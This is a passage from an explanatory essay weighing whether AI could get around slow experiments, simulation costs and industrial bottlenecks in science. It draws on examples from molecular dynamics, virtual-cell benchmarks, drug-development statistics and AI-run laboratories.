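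10⁻³ s / (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ s) = 5 × 10¹¹ steps

or 500 billion. Each step starts from the positions that the last one produced, so extra processors can share out the atoms but not the steps. A simulation has serial time of its own.

Hosu cited a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Computational Chemistry* that describes an atom-by-atom model of a whole gene, GATA4. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2019) announced it as the largest simulation of an entire gene to date, with a billion atoms, and hoped it would help explain how genes turn on and off. The program simulated one nanosecond per day on 130,000 processor cores. But the team was aiming for a record size, so the example makes simulation look slower than it was for most purposes.

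Simulations of smaller systems run much faster, and both computers and programs have improved. Slides from RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, show a 125-fold gain over Fugaku's predecessor. In *Scaling of the GROMACS Molecular Dynamics Code to 65k CPU Cores*, Kutzner, Miletić and colleagues (2025) timed a widely used program on systems of several sizes. The last column of the table is calculated from the speeds.

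| System | Atoms | Nanoseconds per day | Time to simulate one millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATA4 gene (2019) | 1 billion | 1 | 2,700 years |
| Cell-scale test on Fugaku (2021) | 1.6 billion | 8.3 | 330 years |
| Kutzner and colleagues, largest | 204 million | 35 | 78 years |
| Kutzner and colleagues, medium | 53 million | 116 | 24 years |
| Kutzner and colleagues, smallest | 82,000 | 687 | 4 years |

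Anton 3, a computer that D. E. Shaw Research built only for this job, is faster still. The title of the 2021 paper about it gives its speed as "twenty microseconds of molecular dynamics simulation before lunch", so a millisecond would take fifty mornings. Hosu's picture was therefore already out of date for a single protein.

But one run is rarely enough. TACC's *First Atom-Level Structure of Packaged Viral Genome Reveals New Properties, Dynamics* (2024) describes a simulation of a virus with its DNA packed inside. Simulating one microsecond took about a month on the fastest academic supercomputer in the United States, and the researchers had to revise their model many times.

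Ordinary force fields are also approximations, and most of them can't represent a chemical reaction, because they model bonds as springs that never break. Force fields learned from quantum-mechanical calculations are more accurate but much slower. *UBio-MolFM* (August 2026) describes one of the fastest and reports that it runs about a quarter of a step per second for 100,000 atoms on one chip, roughly eight times the speed of a rival model. At that rate, simulating a millisecond would still take the chip more than 60,000 years.

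The motion of the atoms is also chaotic, so no simulation can follow a particular real molecule for long. But Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact course isn't, and biologists usually want statistics, such as how often a protein is open.

### Problems that grow too fast

A more general argument, from computational complexity theory, is that faster computers won't help much, however fast they get. The theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. If the work grows as n², a computer 1,000 times as powerful can handle a problem about 32 times as large in the same time. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, doubling with every item added, the same computer can handle only ten more items. For many practical problems, such as finding the shortest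 route through a list of cities, the work grows exponentially in the worst case for every known method that guarantees the best answer.

The writer Ramez Naam argued against a sudden intelligence explosion by pointing out that computational chemistry is still hard, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. It is still hard because the computation needed for exact results grows so steeply with the size of the problem. His examples included some forms of protein folding.

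The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen answers him in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, and thinks every step of the argument is weak. The argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are of the steeply growing kind, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. On this view, solving them brings only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run, so AI would make little difference either.

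The theorems are about finding exact answers in the worst case, while people usually face typical cases and need answers that are good enough. Programs have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. People can also change a problem that stays hard. For example, a robot that navigates poorly can still work in a warehouse that has lines painted on the floor for it to follow.

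Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors. The computation required can grow with problem size at the same rate for two agents even if one runs a thousand times faster, and the faster one can buy more computers as well.

Gwern's last point is that small advantages can decide outcomes. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3,358, against a peak of 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The standard formula gives the program an expected score per game of

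1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94

If that were its chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time. Companies and investors also compete, and they can reinvest what they gain from a small edge.

Naam also calculated that if designing a mind gets harder as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as they are. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get a mind as intelligent as itself.

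These points defeat the general argument, because complexity theory doesn't show that humans are near the limit of what anyone can compute. They are a weaker defence of simulation, where errors are often harder to check. A route planner can compare the length of its route with a mathematical lower bound to check how good its approximation is, but a chemist using an approximate force field often can't tell how wrong it is without measuring something. Small improvements may also achieve less in simulation than in competition. Being slightly better than Carlsen is enough to win a chess match, but a slightly better model of a tumour may not cure anyone.

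### Skipping the physics

Protein folding turned out to be a poor example for Naam's argument. In simplified versions of the problem, finding the lowest-energy shape is provably hard in the worst case, but cells seldom contain the worst cases because evolution has mostly kept proteins that fold reliably. AlphaFold also predicts the finished shape directly from the amino acid sequence, without simulating the folding. It learned to do this from about 170,000 experimentally measured structures and from the sequences of related proteins.

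The organisers of a 2020 contest tested AlphaFold 2 on unpublished protein structures. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold is a surrogate model, a fast learned model that approximates a slow simulation or an experiment. Surrogates are the main objection to Hosu's premise that getting the result of a process requires computing every step of it. But they need training examples, and experimenters took about fifty years to measure the structures that AlphaFold learned from.

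A predicted protein structure is static, but many proteins work by moving. In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a model on measured structures and a large collection of molecular dynamics runs to predict the movement too. Given the atoms' current positions, the model predicts where they might be after a chosen delay, without computing the steps in between. One prediction can cover five microseconds, which would take ordinary molecular dynamics 2.5 billion steps.

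In one test of the model, PUMA, a floppy protein fragment, started outside the groove of the protein it binds to. The researchers ran 500 simulated trajectories of 6.5 milliseconds each, and PUMA reached its correct position in 78% of them. At the speed in the table above, 687 nanoseconds a day, one such trajectory would take 26 years.

The model is much less accurate than AlphaFold. It found only about half the shapes that molecular dynamics finds for proteins and protein complexes, though it did better for proteins with small molecules attached. Its typical error in free energy, which determines how often a molecule takes each shape, was about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted frequency by a factor of about five, so a shape that the protein takes 10% of the time might be predicted to occur only 2% of the time.

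Almost all the simulations used for training were also shorter than a microsecond. Gastegger and colleagues therefore warn that predictions about slower processes, which would include the PUMA test, are only "qualitative hypotheses" until someone checks them independently. The model can avoid running long simulations, but it hasn't yet been shown to predict their results correctly.

Small amounts of measured data greatly improved the results. For one very large protein complex, the predicted structure was off by 71 ångströms. When the researchers gave the model a single point where two of the chains touch, the error fell to 5 ångströms. The previous version of BioEmu is still better at single proteins. Gastegger and colleagues think this is probably because its developers also trained it on laboratory measurements of protein stability.

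### Virtual cells

Biologists would most like a model that can stand in for a whole cell. "Virtual cell" models learn from experiments in which researchers raise or lower a gene's activity and measure how thousands of other genes respond. A drug company could use such a model to choose which genes to target before running any tests.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders published the best-known test of these models in *Nature Methods* in 2025. They used measurements from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained seven deep-learning models, five of them large general-purpose ones, on all the single genes and half the pairs, and asked them to predict the other half. For comparison they used a formula that requires no training on pairs:

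change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

All seven models had larger errors than the formula. None picked out the pairs with surprising combined effects better than a baseline that predicted no change.

Defenders of the models blame the scoring methods, according to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026). Scoring was a real problem in the first Virtual Cell Challenge, where the rules rewarded exaggeration. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams entered. Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, calculates that the winning entry's average error was over 37 times that of a simple baseline. A regression model that dates from 1970 came 15th, according to its entrants' account in Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). So a high score in 2025 didn't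 show that a model understood cells, and a model that did might still have scored low.

Better tests in 2026 gave the models more favorable results in only one respect. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with three simple baselines on several measures, and again the complex models did not consistently win. For cells from unfamiliar donors, every model's predicted changes correlated above 0.9 with the real ones. But the 50 genes that a model predicted would change most overlapped only about 35% with the 50 that actually did. The models had learned how cells usually respond, but were poor at predicting which genes a particular change would affect.

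The second Virtual Cell Challenge, which ended in November 2026, set a harder task. Teams had to predict how cells would respond when listed genes were turned down, using models that had not been trained on perturbation data from those cell types (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). The organisers supplied only measurements of the cells in their normal state. A score of 0 meant doing no better than predicting the same average response for every gene, and 1 meant doing as well as repeating the experiment.

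According to a Chinese press report, DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the winner, a laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina, scored 0.44. The next six teams scored between 0.31 and 0.34, and the median on the practice leaderboard was 0.07. The best methods now clearly beat a trivial baseline, which softens the 2025 verdict, but they are still far from replacing experiments.

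The leading teams also relied mostly on real experiments on the same genes in other cells, adjusting the results to fit the new cells. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 appeared in public data on the leukaemia cells. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge set of new measurements covering more than 200 types of cell. The runners-up, two independent researchers without a laboratory, built their entry from 222 public datasets, so careful use of old data could also be effective.

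Borrowing from other types of cell works badly where cells differ. Measured responses to the same change in different cells had a similarity of only 0.55, but the ten best models predicted similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. An adviser to Arc said that the models still add little to what a measurement in another type of cell would tell you. The models miss what is special about the diseased cell, which is what a company choosing a drug target wants to know.

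### A bacterium and its 493 genes

Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has instead simulated the chemistry of an entire organism, JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that other scientists stripped down to 493 genes. Each cell contains roughly six billion atoms and divides every 105 minutes. The 2021 test on Fugaku included about a quarter as many atoms, and at its speed, simulating one cell cycle would take two billion years.

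The group therefore leaves out the atoms and tracks the reactions. For scarce molecules, such as the messenger copies of a gene, the program draws random numbers to decide when the next reaction happens. For plentiful ones, such as sugars, it uses ordinary rate equations. By 2022 the group could simulate the first 20 minutes of the cell cycle in three dimensions, and in 2026 it published simulations of the whole cycle, each of which took several days to run. The simulated cells matched real ones in doubling time and in how long their messenger molecules last.

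This counts against the idea that living things are too complicated to simulate. But the program needed measured rates for many reactions, and about 90 of the genes had no known function. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and tens of thousands of times the volume of the simulated cell. The group's method saves computing by relying on existing experimental results, so it can't replace the experiments that produce them.

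### Robots that practise in simulation

For robots, a crude simulation is often enough. The laws that govern a moving leg have been known for centuries, and developers lack only a few numbers, such as the friction of the floor or the delay in a motor. But if the simulator has one of these slightly wrong, a robot trained in it may fail in the real world.

Developers deal with this by varying the numbers during practice, a method called domain randomisation. Suppose a robot has to hold a block that weighs one newton between two fingers. The force with which each finger must press is at least

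weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

If the coefficient of friction is always 0.5 in the simulator, the robot learns to press with one newton. If the real figure is 0.4, the block slips, because holding it takes 1.25 newtons. A robot that has practised with friction from 0.3 to 0.7 learns to press with about 1.7 newtons, which works throughout that range. Varied practice also helps a robot with a memory, because it can learn to use its first few movements to work out what conditions it is in.

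In 2018, OpenAI used randomised practice in simulation to teach a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. The real hand then managed a median of 13 turns in a row before failing, compared with zero when the practice wasn't randomised. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich improved the simulator for a walking robot. The motors were the one part they couldn't model well, so they trained a surrogate for them on about four minutes of measurements and added it to the simulator.

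Randomisation can produce a grip that is too strong for fragile objects, since 1.7 newtons would crush anything that breaks at 1.5. It also works only if the true value lies within the range tested. A robot developer who is unsure about friction can try every plausible value, but a biologist who doesn't know which genes interact has no comparable set of options to test. Randomisation therefore does little for virtual cells, even though it can make crude robot simulators useful. Robots also have the advantage that they can tighten their grip when they see a block start to slip.

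### Checking the simulator

So simulation can replace much experimental work where people know the laws that govern a system and the system is small enough to compute, as with robot legs. It can also do so where people have measured enough examples for a model to learn the pattern, as with protein structures. A human cell's response to a new drug doesn't meet either condition yet, and if Reed is right, neither does a market's response to a new product.

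Hosu made a similar point in passing, but he underrated both cases. A robot hand is not a simple system. AlphaFold used 170,000 measured structures to produce more than a thousand predictions for each one, so a surrogate can multiply scarce data, though it can't start from nothing. AGI could presumably extend this by writing better surrogates and choosing the measurements that would improve them most.

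Kelly objected that somebody would still have to check a simulation against the real system. That is true, but even an unreliable model can save a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 out of a million possible drugs work in a laboratory test. A poor model picks out 800 of them, along with 1% of the drugs that don't work, which is 9,990. A chemist testing only the model's picks would need about 13 tests to find each working drug, instead of 1,000. The drug would still need clinical trials.

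An entry in the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge shows how much checking a simulator needs. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do most of the research under a person's guidance. The official grader, which compared predictions with real cells, accepted only two entries a day, so the agents built an imitation of it from public data. Over 34 days, they used the imitation to score 4,550 experiments and sent 47 entries to the official grader.

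At first the imitation predicted the official score poorly, with a correlation of 0.24. One early change improved the imitation score six times as much as the official one. The agents rebuilt the imitation whenever the two scores diverged, and the correlation rose to about 0.8. Their final entry scored 0.22 and came 102nd out of 807, at a cost of about $7,700. Several of the biggest improvements followed repairs to the imitation rather than new ideas about cells. The agents could learn what needed repair only from official results, which arrived at most twice a day.

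## Experiments and calendar time

Biology experiments take longer than waiting for an official grader that returns results twice a day. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, a mouse pregnancy lasts three weeks, and a cancer trial may follow patients for five years. Kelly noted on The Technium that nobody can speed up a cell's slow metabolism, and he expected a goal like immortality to need many generations of experiments on living organisms, in addition to any on people.

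Machines can be just as slow to test. Duraisamy points out in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that a new airliner needs prototypes and thousands of hours of physical tests. He guesses that AI could help with about 30% of what holds aviation back, which would limit the speed-up to 1.4 times. His figure for pure mathematics is 90%, which would limit the speed-up to ten times. The percentages are only illustrations, and he grants that they could change once AI becomes capable enough.

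The premise is plainly true for any single experiment. People disagree about how many experiments have to be done one after another, and how long each has to run.

### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei accepts the premise and still expects very fast progress. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would solve everything within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He borrows a question from economics, which is how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei asks the same about intelligence, imagining millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He lists five things that could limit what they achieve:

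- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- *Constraints from people.* These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
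- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light.

Kelly would object to little of this, and he had used particle physics as an example himself sixteen years earlier. A list of limits can't settle the argument without showing how much of a project's time each limit takes up and whether that can change. Amodei thinks it can, because in the long run he expects intelligence to provide ways around the other factors, such as a test on cells in a dish that replaces a test on live animals. A sceptic can reply that developing that test would also take experiments.

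Amodei bases his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 on an estimate that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many began as cheap side projects, so he thinks they depend on talent more than on money or long experiments. He guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often.

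His best example is CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to see what it could do. That overstates how long they had the evidence they needed. They first had to sequence enough viruses to notice that the bacteria were storing pieces of viral DNA, and experiments on yoghurt bacteria showed only in 2007 that the stored DNA protected them. A better thinker could therefore probably have saved only some of the 25 years.

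Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, though both are a hundred times the current pace. The difference is how much time there is for experiments that must be done one after another. If an advance takes five year-long experiments, each depending on the one before, ten years is enough to complete them, along with thousands of other such sequences in parallel, but one year is not.

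### One drug from idea to approval

Drug development shows how much the number of failures matters. The first two columns of figures in the table are widely used estimates from *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The other columns are calculated from these estimates.

| Stage | Years | Chance of success | Projects needed per approval | Project-years per approval |
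|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Turn one into a promising drug | 1.5 | 75% | 19.4 | 29.2 |
| Improve it | 2.0 | 85% | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Test it in animals | 1.0 | 69% | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Phase I: safety in a few people | 1.5 | 54% | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| Phase II: first signs of benefit | 2.5 | 34% | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 70% | 1.6 | 3.9 |
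| Regulators' review | 1.5 | 91% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% | | 125 |

Suppose AI speeds up only design and analysis, and the first three stages consist entirely of that work. The second assumption probably overstates the speedup, because chemists spend much of those years making and testing molecules. For a drug that succeeds, these stages take 4.5 of the 13.5 years, so p in Amdahl's formula is one third. If design and analysis took no time at all, development would be 1.5 times as fast and would still take nine years.

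But 24 projects have to start for one to reach patients, and together they take 125 project-years. The first three stages make up 66% of that total because many projects fail before they reach a trial. Instant design would cut the total to 42 project-years. If AI also halved the failure rate at every later stage, the total would fall to 16, since 2.4 drugs instead of 8.6 would have to enter Phase I for each approval.

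| What AI does | Years for a drug that succeeds | Project-years per approval | Gain in project-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 125 | – |
| Makes design instant | 9 | 42 | 3× |
| Also halves later failures | 9 | 16 | 8× |
| Also prevents all later failures | 9 | 9 | 14× |

So the gain ranges from 3 to 14 times, depending on how many failures AI can prevent, even though AI never shortens a trial. Preventing failures doesn't always get the drug to patients sooner. If companies test many candidates side by side, it mostly saves money, and the first success still takes nine years. If each attempt depends on what researchers learned from the last, failures also delay the drug. A drug that fails at the end of Phase II has used up five years since its design, so with three such failures in a row before a success, patients wait 24 years instead of nine.

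### Getting more from each experiment

Critics of the premise expect AI to change the trials too, by detecting success earlier and reducing the number of trials wasted on drugs that won't work. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit how fast research can go, AI can design a better next experiment by comparing earlier results with the competing hypotheses on a scale no person could match.

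There is good evidence that drug developers could choose better which drugs to test. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval when human genetics linked their target to the disease. Much of that genetic evidence is in public databases. The finding is a correlation, and companies already know about it, but it suggests that many failures are avoidable.

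Testing more patients at once can also save time, within limits. A trial of a heart drug can't show whether the drug works until a certain number of heart attacks have occurred. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year, 3,000 patients will have 150 heart attacks in five years, and 15,000 patients will have that many in one. Finding and paying for 12,000 more patients is hard, but it shortens the wait by four years.

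Amodei adds that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and a benefit that small takes a huge trial to detect. He contrasts this with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to win approval and arguably should have taken about two.

Sceptics can also cite Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Its scientists settled the design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it for emergency use in December. Faster thinking could have saved two days at most, although the quick design depended on years of earlier research. Still, eleven months is very short for a vaccine. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, developers overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and the virus was spreading so widely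 that researchers could test the vaccine on 30,000 volunteers and have an answer within months. Calendar time can therefore shrink a great deal even without AGI, but in this case that took money and an epidemic as well as ingenuity.

### Long-term safety and ageing

Adding patients to a trial doesn't shorten the wait for a harm that takes twenty years to appear. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then between 15 and 22. Even a trial with a million mothers would have found almost none of these cancers in its first ten years.

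Researchers often try to avoid such waits by measuring an early marker, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. This works only if changing the marker also changes the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. When researchers later ran a proper trial of two of the drugs, 63 of 755 treated patients died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A superintelligence might have suspected the problem from what people already knew about the heart, but to be sure it would still have needed data on deaths, or on something very close to them.

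Ageing is the hardest case because the outcome takes decades to appear. Amodei thinks research on it may most need a reliable marker of how fast a person is ageing. Researchers could use stored blood from old studies to find which markers predict an early death, without waiting for new results. They couldn't use it to show that a drug which improves the marker also lengthens life, and the heart drugs improved a marker without lengthening life.

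Some of the waiting is avoidable even here. About 3% of 75-year-olds in rich countries die each year. If a drug halved that, a trial with 5,000 people in each group would see about 75 deaths in the treated group and 150 in the other within a year, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The trial would not show whether a 30-year-old could safely take the drug for 50 years. Amodei's compressed century includes a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. Even if that happened on his schedule, no one could confirm it for many decades.

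A lack of long-term safety data doesn't always delay a drug, though. Doctors gave COVID vaccines to billions of people without twenty years of safety data because waiting would have been worse. The reply is strongest for treatments that healthy young people would take for life, and weak for a drug that might save patients who would otherwise die within a year.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of drugs discovered with AI up to the end of 2023. In Phase I, 21 of 24 had succeeded, compared with the 54% that Paul and colleagues assumed for drugs in general. In Phase II, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate, although with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If the Phase I result held up and nothing else changed, the 42 project-years left after instant design would drop to about 33. That would be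 useful, but most drugs fail in Phase II, because it is the first test of whether the scientists were right about the disease.

The best-known case is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for animal tests in about 18 months, compared with the 4.5 years in the table. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. These results are promising but preliminary, because each group had fewer than 20 patients. The project began in 2019, and even with three years saved on design, the drug had not entered Phase III six years later.

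Other drugs found with AI have failed in trials, as conventional drugs often do. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did not beat a placebo in 2023. In 2025, Recursion dropped a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm encouraging early scans.

AI has since become much better at the design stage. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, reports that Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked. This task used to take a specialist weeks or months for each target. But finding a protein that sticks to its target is an early step towards a drug. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall wrote in September 2026 that drug discovery had not sped up nearly as much as mathematics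 recently had.

### Laboratories run by AI

Outside the clinic, AI has begun to run experiments itself. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After 29,527 recipes in six rounds, the protein cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published figure, and each litre of mixture yielded 27% more of it.

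Some of the improvement came from people. Between rounds, the staff changed the DNA, prepared better cell extract and fixed problems with the robots' dispensing. Before the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the best existing recipe, and performance then rose sharply. All the recipes made the same standard test protein, so the gain may not carry over fully to other proteins.

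The project took six months, but each mixture needed only about 20 hours to react, so the six rounds required about five days of reaction time. Large rounds may have had to go through the machines in batches, but even then the reactions can account for only a small part of the six months. Much of the rest was presumably spent ordering chemicals, preparing materials, repairing procedures and waiting for machines. AGI could organise some of that better, and better robots could do more of it.

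A chemistry project in 2026 needed even fewer rounds. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 worked with an automated laboratory at the company Molecule.one to improve a reaction that drug chemists use to join carbon to nitrogen. It generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists picked four of the best to test. One proposal, to add a mild oxidant called TEMPO, surprised the chemists. Over two rounds and 10,080 small reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, 11 gave higher yields, and in eight of those the yield more than doubled.

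A chemist running three reactions each working day would need about 13 years to run that many, but the whole project took three months. This shows how many reactions an automated laboratory can fit into two rounds. It isn't a fiftyfold gain in discovery, because a good chemist would have run far fewer. Two of the other three proposals held up in the laboratory, and one proved wrong.

In tests described in OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 also improved a standard method for copying DNA into bacteria. The method became 79 times as efficient as the baseline, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI's GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology*. All three projects were about as favourable to AI as laboratory work gets, because each experiment took about a day and gave a number that was easy to compare.

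Automated labs can also produce results faster than scientists can check them. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, announced 41 new materials after 17 days of nearly unattended work. Other chemists doubted that the materials were new. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the team published a correction in January 2026, revising its claims about both the materials' novelty and what the robots had made.

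### A growing backlog

Most scientists have no robotic laboratory, and for them AI mainly speeds up the work around the experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. That is about 16% of a 45-hour week, enough to raise output by just under a fifth if nothing else limited it.

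In the same survey, 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that 44% had seen their main bottleneck move to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

This is what Amdahl's formula predicts, but the evidence is fairly weak. The scientists reported their own impressions, and they came from online panels that may have attracted heavy users of AI. A longer backlog also isn't necessarily bad. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year gains nothing from having fifty instead of twelve if it picks at random, but it might gain a lot if AI can tell which ten are best. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions, however, which is discouraging on that point.

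Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), based on 207,000 research sessions, estimates how much AI could increase scientific output. If AI did everything except the physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives its estimate for chemistry with current AI as a 1.41-fold increase. Amdahl's formula would give at most a 2.5-fold increase for a 40% physical share. Anthropic's figure is presumably higher because its model holds the research budget fixed, so laboratories can spend the money they save on non-physical work to do more bench work. The model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, and it measures how much research gets done, not how soon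 any particular cure arrives.

Robots could take over part of the remaining 40%. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. These laboratories can also be too expensive for most scientists.

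## Tools, factories and energy

Automated laboratories are expensive because building them takes machines that also had to be built. Hosu thinks all progress works like this. His Bronze Age smiths lacked hot enough furnaces, a way to mine the ore, the right mix of iron and carbon for steel, and trade routes for the materials. Bronze tools slowly led to better tools, which led to steel. He also imagines Max Planck growing up among Stone Age hunter-gatherers. Planck might have become a very clever hunter or shaman, but he would not have discovered quantum theory.

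Hosu thinks the same is true today. Anyone who wants a better battery or electron microscope has to wait thousands of hours while factories make the tools for better factories. Building a brilliantly designed starship would still take rare metals and radioactive materials, which Hosu thinks the people who control them would rather use for jewellery and bombs.

One of Hosu's readers on LessWrong replied that technology is more a matter of technique than of tools. Some people can walk naked into a jungle and come out a few days later with clothes, weapons and a basket of food, but Hosu couldn't do this with the same materials. The reader had also seen a textbook on building a machine shop starting from one lathe, and a video of someone making an electric battery from materials Stone Age people could have gathered. On this view, an AGI that knew enough could do without much of the equipment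 people now rely on.

### Steel and quanta

The history of steel, Hosu's own example, supports the reader. Bronze Age furnaces were hot enough to make iron. The oldest kind of iron furnace turns ore into a spongy lump of iron at about 1,200°C, without melting the iron, and copper smelters reached similar temperatures. Iron ore is also far more common than the tin in bronze. Early smiths mostly lacked techniques, such as hammering the waste out of the lump and heating iron in charcoal to turn it into steel.

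Making steel by the ton required existing industry as well as a new technique. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that he could make steel by blowing air through molten iron. The carbon in the iron burned and supplied the heat, so he needed no extra fuel, and the price of steel eventually fell from about £40 a ton to £6 or £7. The method was simple, but it needed blast furnaces to supply the molten iron and steam engines to pump the air. The first companies to license it failed because their ore contained phosphorus, which made the steel brittle. Bessemer had happened to use ore with very little phosphorus. In 1878 Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist finally showed that a different lining for the vessel would remove it. A better chemist might have saved much of those 22 years, since the solution required only new bricks for the lining and no new industry.

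Planck's case supports Hosu's argument better. Planck found his formula for heat radiation in October 1900, after the physicist Heinrich Rubens told him about new measurements that the existing formula didn't fit. Rubens had made them in Berlin with instruments that no hunter-gatherer could have built.

But AGI would arrive in a world that already has blast furnaces, infrared detectors and chip factories, not among hunter-gatherers. Hosu's argument therefore applies only to what AGI could do beyond the reach of today's tools, and how soon it could do it.

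Hosu's claim that owners would demand proof before handing over resources is weaker. People often hand over resources to anyone who seems likely to make them money. According to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, and the agency expected them to invest 75% more in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. They are doing this before AGI exists and without that proof.

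### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some techniques are very hard to pass on because they depend on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it down. Noah Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does it. The skill consists of countless small tricks spread across different employees, many of whom don't realise they are using them. Smith argues that if the skill could be written down or explained, Chinese hackers would have stolen the blueprint or China would have paid former employees millions for it.

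China has the same kind of advantage in refining rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate from one another. Its refiners have spent four decades learning chemical techniques, so American or Japanese companies can't quickly match their costs.

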